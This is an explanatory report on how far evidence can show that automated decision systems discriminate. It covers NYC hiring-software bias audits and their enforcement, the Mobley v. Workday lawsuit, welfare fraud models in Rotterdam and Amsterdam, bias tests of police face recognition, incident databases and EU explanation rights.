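A ratio above 1 should be impossible under the law's definition. Such a ratio appears when an auditor leaves the most selected group out of the comparison, for instance because the group is very small.

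The 53% in the first row sounds alarming, but an audit contains many ratios. With two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and their fourteen combinations, there can be 23. The top group in each of these sets has a ratio of 1 by definition, which leaves 20 that could fall below 0.8. If each had a 4% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.96^{20} \approx 56\%$$

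The 4% figure is realistic, since 96% of the 386 ratios in an earlier study of 13 reports were above 0.8. So most published ratios pass the four-fifths rule, but about half of the audits contain one that doesn't. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. Small groups in these comparisons can also produce low ratios by chance.

In 41% of the sets of results that included a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white group's. The other 59% showed fewer clear trends.

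#### Applicants who did not state their race or sex

Many applicants don't answer demographic questions, and some audits left out more people than they included. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. If $a_{\text{app}}$ people from a group applied, $a_{\text{sel}}$ of them advanced, and $x$ applicants are missing from the demographic data, the group's true selection rate lies in the range

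$$\frac{a_{\text{sel}}}{a_{\text{app}} + x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{a_{\text{sel}} + x}{a_{\text{app}} + x}$$

when all the missing people might belong to it. Suppose 80 of 200 women advanced, men advanced at the same rate of 40%, and 100 applicants didn't give their sex. The women's rate could then be anything from 27% to 60%, and their ratio to the men's rate anything from 0.67 to 1.5.

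Across the audits that gave enough information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed the missing applicants were distributed like the others, the share fell to 28%.

#### Audits without real applicants

The law lets auditors use test data when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports did so. Some auditors produced scores with a random number generator, so those scores can't be used to tell how the software treats people. In another set of test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

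The 116 audits are also not all independent. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington about tools from the vendor HireVue probably share the same analyses, so counting them separately would give those tools too much weight.

### Employers that published nothing

Most employers have posted no audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and candidate notices from 13. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

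*Null Compliance* explains why the numbers can't show that about 95% of employers are breaking the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Employers decide for themselves whether they do any of these things. Two companies could use identical software, and only the one that gave it more weight would need an audit. Other employers may not use such software, may not know about the law, or may have put the audit where nobody can find it.

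Some employers may have completed an audit and decided not to publish it. The maximum fine is \$1,500 per violation per day, or \$547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost more. An employer with bad results therefore has a reason to withhold them, so the published ratios are probably better than those of hiring software in general, though by an unknown amount.

#### The state's audit of the city

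In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 (report 2024-N-6), and called that enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors phoned test complaints in to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

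DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches of the audit rules, including rules on the quality of the audits and the independence of the people who did them. These were not cases of discrimination. DCWP had taken the 32 names from lists of companies that had published audits, so the comparison doesn't cover most companies, which had not published one.

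The number of complaints is also a poor measure of how common these failures are. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), then DCWP's commissioner, told the city council that the agency had received few complaints and was not an expert in AI or discrimination. Applicants often don't know that software has assessed them, and three-quarters of the auditors' own calls were misrouted, so a low number of complaints doesn't show that problems are rare.

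DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding breaches without them. Its approach may change under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Levine has a larger staff and a new research division, and has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority.

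### Mobley v. Workday

The largest American lawsuit over hiring software has not produced a finding of discrimination either. Derek Mobley, who is black and over 40 and has disabilities, sued Workday, whose software many large employers use, in 2023. He blames the software for his rejection from more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours, by employers that used Workday's tools. Workday says the claims are false. According to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*, the company says its technology considers only job qualifications, not protected traits, and does not make hiring decisions.

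#### What the judge has decided

So far, Judge Rita Lin has ruled on which claims may continue and who may join them. In 2024 she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let others proceed. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval to a collective of applicants aged 40 and over, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* explains that the applicants had alleged a single policy of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen people, and that Workday could challenge the approval after both sides had exchanged evidence.

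On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled that applicants from outside California could sue under the state's law, because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software rejects people with disabilities by using "proxy indicators", such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier ruling on the age claims.

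Workday says it ignores protected traits. If the proxy claim is true, that would not rule out discrimination, because months in hospital can leave a gap in an applicant's work history. The judge has decided only that the applicants may try to prove the proxy claim. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reported that she had approved a class action, but she has not yet certified a class.

#### What the two sides now argue

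In September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to certify nationwide classes. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they claim that Workday's tools learn from past hiring and apply common screening logic for all employers. They rely on disparate impact, so they must show that the tools disadvantage a protected group, but not that anyone intended it. Federal agencies are unlikely to bring such cases themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that an April 2025 executive order told them to stop using disparate impact.

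Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. The company says that employers switch on and configure the features themselves, and that no evidence shows its AI assessed most of the 15,000 people. It also says the applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

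That comparison would be weak evidence even if Workday describes it correctly, because most job applications fail anyway. If software cut older applicants' chance of an interview from 4% to 2%, their failure rate would rise from 96% to 98%, and few individuals would notice. A better test would compare interview rates by age at employers with and without the features. Workday says the data exchanged in the case contain no ages, and that the applicants' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

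Lin has scheduled a hearing for 9 March 2027. Even a final judgment would concern one company's products. Other cases may end without any finding about software. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent decisions in which employers defeated discrimination claims without the court deciding whether they had used AI. The number of successful lawsuits is therefore a poor guide to how often hiring software discriminates. Laboratory studies of language models can show how a given model responds to a given prompt, but not how many employers use it that way.

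### Welfare fraud in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam also used a model to look for fraud, as Dutch authorities had in the childcare benefits scandal. From 2017 to 2021, the city used it to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. For *Inside the Suspicion Machine*, an investigation by WIRED and Lighthouse Reports, Constantaras, Geiger and colleagues (2023) obtained the model and the data behind it, which outsiders almost never manage, and reconstructed how it worked.

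The city had trained the model on 12,707 earlier investigations. The model used 500 decision trees to combine 315 pieces of information about each person into a risk score between 0 and 1. The inputs included the length of a person's last relationship, whether they played sport, and caseworkers' opinions of them.

The reporters had access to the model, so they could test counterfactual pairs. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all raised the score. The model did not use ethnicity, but it had more than 20 inputs about language, which can act as proxies for ethnicity. Some inputs recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so praise and criticism could have the same effect on the score.

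These experiments show what the model relied on, but not how many people the city wrongly investigated as a result. Counting them would require knowing who had broken the rules, including among the people it didn't investigate.

#### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems with a model called Smart Check, which would select welfare applications for closer review. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun reported on the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), for MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, the type of readable model that does best in comparisons on tabular data. The developers gave it only 15 inputs and left out gender, nationality and age.

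The developers trained the model on about 3,400 earlier investigations. In tests, the first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers then gave some training examples more weight than others, which nearly eliminated the gap.

In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women more often than men. It also selected more people for investigation than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding those who had made mistakes. Amsterdam abandoned the project that November, after spending about €500,000 on it.

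Amsterdam's correction fitted past investigations, but new applicants were different. Similarly, the chest X-ray networks that were fair in Boston were less fair elsewhere. The reporting does not establish that a spurious cue caused the reversal in Amsterdam, and with only 1,600 applications, chance could explain some of the difference.

Evidence from two cities can't show how often welfare systems fail. Rotterdam is well documented because it released far more information than other authorities, and Amsterdam because it measured errors by group in a pilot and let reporters watch. An authority that did neither would leave no comparable evidence, whether or not its model worked.

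### Face recognition by the police

Official testing is much better for face recognition. Police software is meant to identify people by comparing a picture with a database, whereas the services in *Gender Shades* classified faces as male or female. The police software can miss a person who is in the database, or it can suggest a match for someone who isn't in it, which can lead the police to an innocent person.

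The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face-recognition software that developers submit. For *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million photographs of over 8 million people. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In tests on American police photographs, these rates were highest for Native Americans and also elevated for black and Asian people. Women usually had more false matches than men. Rates of missed matches varied much less between groups.

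The differences depended heavily on the developer. Several algorithms from China did not have a higher false-match rate for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data matter, and some of the most accurate algorithms had no detectable difference in false matches when they searched a database. NIST has kept testing new algorithms and publishing results by group, so the 2019 figures describe an older generation. Developers also choose what to submit, and a police force may use a different version or setting from the one NIST tested.

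The British results are closer to actual use. In December 2025 the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's test of the software police forces used to search the Police National Database. The table gives the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the database that still returned a possible match. The rates are for a low threshold, at which two faces need not be very similar to count as a match.

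| Person in the picture | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The software would return a wrong candidate in about 4 of every 10,000 such searches for white people and about 990 of every 10,000 for black women. An officer is supposed to check each candidate, so these are not rates of wrongful arrest.

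A higher threshold reduces the gap but gives police fewer leads. The Guardian reported that when forces raised the threshold to reduce the bias, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and that the forces then went back to the lower threshold. The Home Office said in December 2025 that it had bought a replacement in which independent tests had found no statistically significant bias.

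In 2023 the laboratory also tested the live system that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used on passers-by. False alarms did not differ significantly between groups at the forces' usual threshold, but at lower thresholds the system produced more of them for black people.

As in *Gender Shades*, these differences in error rates don't show what caused them. The cause doesn't matter to someone the police wrongly suspect, but a developer needs to know it to fix the fault.

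### What incident databases can count

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI systems. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news reports. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56.4% more than in 2023.

Such a count can prove that a kind of failure has happened and give a minimum number of reported cases, but it can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many systems were in use or how many decisions they made. The rise in 2024 could mean that AI systems failed more often, that more people used them, or that journalists paid more attention.

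The entries also differ in scale, since a single one may cover one offensive photo label or a government programme that harmed tens of thousands of families. A less visible fault, such as using medical spending as a training label, may never enter the database unless researchers obtain the records. Even when a failure is recorded, the news report behind it seldom establishes whether the cause was a spurious cue, a bad label or a person who ignored the software.

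### What people can find out under EU law

Most of the people in these cases could not tell why a system had selected or rejected them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025, in a case against the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated assessment of her creditworthiness.

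The court decided that the company had to explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result, as in a counterfactual pair. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

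An applicant could learn from such an explanation that a gap in her employment history lowered her score, but not whether the software treats women worse than men, because that requires other people's results. The right also covers only solely automated decisions with serious effects. The court held in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. An employer whose recruiters read every application could still argue that the right doesn't apply.

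The EU's AI Act goes further on that point. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, even if a person made the final choice. High-risk uses include recruitment, public benefits, credit scoring and much police work. Developers will also have to document these systems, manage the quality of their training data and allow for human oversight. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.
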